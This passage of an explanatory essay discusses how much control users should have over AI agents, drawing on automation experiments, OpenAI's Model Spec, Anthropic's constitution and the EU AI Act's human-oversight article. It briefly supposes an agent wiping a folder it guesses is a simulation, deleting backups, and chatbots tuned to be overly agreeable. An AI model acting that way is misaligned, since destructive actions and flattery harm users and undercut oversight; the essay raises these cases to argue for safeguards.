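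Training also takes time that many users won't give. The students in the experiment with missed faults attended two four-hour sessions, which is reasonable for a plant operator but not for someone trying out an office assistant. Practice can also make people too wary. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust fell sharply after an early failure, recovered slowly while the aid worked correctly, and never reached the level of the group that saw no early failure. If the system is reliable, that wariness may lead users to choose too low a setting.

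### Suggesting a setting

Software can also recommend a setting that would suit the user. For example, after an agent has spent a month asking a worker to approve deletions, the software could recommend that the agent ask only about files outside the project folder, and the worker could accept or refuse. The worker doesn't have to compare all the options, but the designer has to decide whether to base the recommendation on what the worker likes or on what gives the best results.

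Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, tested a way of combining the two. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city while an assistant suggested turns. It explained each suggestion with a sentence, a picture with important areas highlighted, or a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions). About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned to spot these by irrelevant details in the explanation, such as a mention of the weather.

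In a first experiment with 30 people, sentences were the most popular form of explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with highlighted pictures. But individuals' preferences did not predict their performance. For example, those who liked the pictures best did not do best with them.

In the second experiment, with 60 people, software chose the form of each explanation. It used people's yes-or-no ratings to estimate which forms they liked, and their wrong turns to estimate which forms helped them. It then combined the two:

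chance of using a form = λ × (chance based on preference) + (1 − λ) × (chance based on performance)

The software set λ by predicting where the person would turn. λ was high, giving preference more weight, when the software expected a correct turn, and low when it expected a mistake. Suppose someone loves the highlighted pictures but does badly with them, so that the chance of showing one is 70% based on preference alone and 10% based on performance alone. The software would show a highlighted picture 64% of the time with a λ of 0.9, and 22% of the time with a λ of 0.2.

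People accepted fewer wrong suggestions under this mixture than when the software followed only their preferences (p = .02), and they took more direct routes. They rated the preference-only version more favourably during the drives, but afterwards they tended to think the mixture had suited them better. Silva and colleagues suggest that people cared more about reaching the goal than about getting the explanations they had asked for. If so, a rating given at the moment of choice is a poor basis for a recommendation.

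Giving everyone sentences worked about as well as the mixture. A good default may therefore be enough when one option suits most people, although each comparison probably involved only about 15 people and could have missed a moderate difference. The software also, unusually, had the right turn for every junction, whereas a file-tidying agent has no such information about which files the worker will miss.

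Because the software made the choice, this experiment tests what a recommendation should take into account, not whether users should make the final decision. The air traffic and army aviation experiments described earlier address that question more directly. In those experiments, people generally did better when the computer suggested a change than when it imposed one.

OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the point, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's actual decision. By the same reasoning, an agent could point out that a folder has no backup and propose a stricter setting, but it should not assume that the worker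 has agreed to it.

The drawback is that users have to evaluate each suggestion, and they may stop doing so. A worker who accepts every recommendation without reading it has in effect let the machine choose, but is still responsible for the result.

### Letting the system make the change

The case for automatic changes is strongest when the user plainly isn't paying attention. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) tested such changes in *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*. Thirty-one people drove a simulated car at a steady 70 km/h, and six times during each drive they had to change a CD in a player beside them. They drove once without help. On another drive, automatic steering took over when an eye tracker detected that they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds, and handed back control after they had watched the road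 for 4.5 seconds. The remaining drive reversed this rule, so the car steered itself until the driver looked away, and then the driver had to steer. Some manufacturers use a milder version of the reversed rule to discourage inattention.

| Median result | No help | Automation takes over when the driver looks away | Automation hands back when the driver looks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
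| Largest distance from the lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload (0–100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Drivers who liked it best | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The average distance was smallest when the car handed back control, because it steered itself for 76% of that drive. But the largest errors matter more for safety. The lane was 5 metres wide, so a car 3.14 metres from the centre is more than halfway out of it. Peak errors were significantly smaller when the car stepped in to help than with either alternative.

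With automatic steering, drivers looked away from the road more and scored slightly higher on the CD task. This did no harm in the experiment because the steering never failed and there was no other traffic. A driver who gets used to looking away could be in trouble the first time the system fails to detect the lane markings.

The experiment also can't show that a machine chooses when to switch control better than a driver would, since no driver could make the switch themselves. Three of the 13 people who left comments said they would rather change control themselves. No one drove with the automation on all the time either, which, with perfect steering, would have given the best lane-keeping. Steering by hand between distractions is meant to keep the driver alert and in practice, but drives of about six minutes are too short to test whether it does.

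Automatic changes can also surprise people. When control went back to the driver, the simulated wheels jumped to match the position of the steering wheel, which might not have been straight. Cabrall and colleagues think this may explain some of the large errors. In the version that handed back control, the only advance warning was a bar on the dashboard that turned yellow 0.75 seconds before the change. The driver was by definition looking somewhere else at that point, so a sound would have worked better than a light. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues' *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a 2024 review for the US Army, recommends ample warning and a clear signal of when and why control is changing.

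For the file-tidying agent, the safe change is in the opposite direction, returning control to the user. A car needs steering every second, so the machine has to act if the driver doesn't, but a deletion can usually wait. The software could therefore go back to asking whenever the agent is about to delete an unusual number of files or a file with no backup. Automated review of coding agents already works somewhat like this, one action at a time.

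A sensible rule is to let the software tighten a setting automatically but require the worker's consent to loosen it. If the software stopped asking for approval because the worker had approved the last 100 requests, it might make permanent a permission that the worker had given out of fatigue. Requiring consent does mean some lost work, for example when the worker arrives in the morning to find that the agent has been waiting for an answer since six the previous evening.

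### Defaults and limits

A provider can also fix some behaviours in advance, let users adjust others within a range, and set the defaults for those. For file deletion, the provider might have the agent ask before every deletion by default, let the worker turn this off inside the project folder, and never let the agent delete the backups.

OpenAI's Model Spec applies this idea to a whole model. The October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

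The rules differ in how easily people can change them. Mowshowitz explains that only OpenAI can set root-level rules. Users can override user-level principles with an explicit instruction, and guidelines are weak defaults that even an implied wish can override. The new version moved control of side effects, such as deleted files, from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive some of the care the model would otherwise take. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

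Under a related rule that stayed at root level, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. For example, an agent should not wipe a folder just because it guesses the folder is part of a simulation.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a similar structure. A few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, apply whatever anyone asks. Within Anthropic's limits, the businesses that build products on Claude can adjust its defaults or restrict what users may change. Users can make further adjustments within the limits those businesses set, for example by asking for blunt feedback. Claude is also meant to be warier of requests to loosen its behaviour than of requests to be more careful, much like the rule suggested above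 for deletions.

The two documents differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as built on principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue. A rule is easier to turn into a setting, because a user can predict what it will do. Judgement may work better in an unforeseen case, such as a file named "old" that turns out to be the only copy of a contract, but the user can't tell in advance how the model will decide.

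Both documents guide how the companies train their models, but neither technically prevents a trained model from doing something it shouldn't. Where a mistake would be serious, ordinary software gives better protection. For example, an agent whose account has no permission to delete the backups can't delete them, however the model interprets its instructions. For everyday mistakes, a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days is better still, because it makes many wrong settings harmless without limiting users' choices.

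### Whom a default suits

A default that is best on average can be wrong for most users. In the earlier example, asking only about deletions outside the project folder, instead of about every deletion, saves 31 minutes a month but lets through two unwanted deletions. Suppose 70% of workers have backups and can restore a file in five minutes, while the other 30% need three hours to recreate one. The first group would lose ten minutes and should use the looser setting, while the second would lose six hours and should use the stricter one.

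With the looser setting, users lose an average of 115 minutes a month and save only 31. A provider that minimised the average loss would therefore make the agent ask every time, which is the wrong setting for 70% of its users. It would do better to check whether a backup exists and choose each user's starting setting accordingly. That works only when the software can detect the difference that matters. It can't easily tell, for example, whether someone asking for warmth wants comfort or a second opinion.

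Providers also have their own interests. People tend to like agreeable chatbots, so a company that measures success by how often users return has a reason to set the default warmth higher than is good for them. A company that sells an agent's work has a reason to keep interruptions rare. A company that fears bad publicity may err the other way and impose limits that mostly protect its reputation.

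Publishing the rules lets outsiders look for such biases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as part of an effort to build AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". But publication helps only with what the document covers. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, described a warm, empathetic and helpful default style that users could adapt. The October 2026 version drops much of the detailed style guidance. This may give the model more freedom to suit each user, but it also gives outsiders less to check its default style against. Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted passages, such as an instruction to love humanity, were never about style.

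### What European law will require

Lawmakers can set limits that bind the provider as well as the user. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many of those used in hiring, education and credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

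- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

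These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Most office assistants fall outside Article 14. The file-tidying agent would probably fall under it if an employer used it to screen job applications and delete the ones it rejected. The recruiter would then need a real chance to reverse a rejection, which is hard if the application has been deleted. Keeping rejected files for a few months would do more for oversight than asking the recruiter to approve each deletion.

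The requirement to stay aware of over-reliance looks like the least effective item on the list. All the students in the AutoCAMS experiments had been told that the aid could fail, but most of those who received only that warning still overlooked the first fault it missed. A provider could satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning that changes very little. Regulators would learn more by asking for test results. A provider could plant harmless errors in a trial version, have ordinary recruiters oversee it for several weeks, and report how many errors they caught in time to reverse them.
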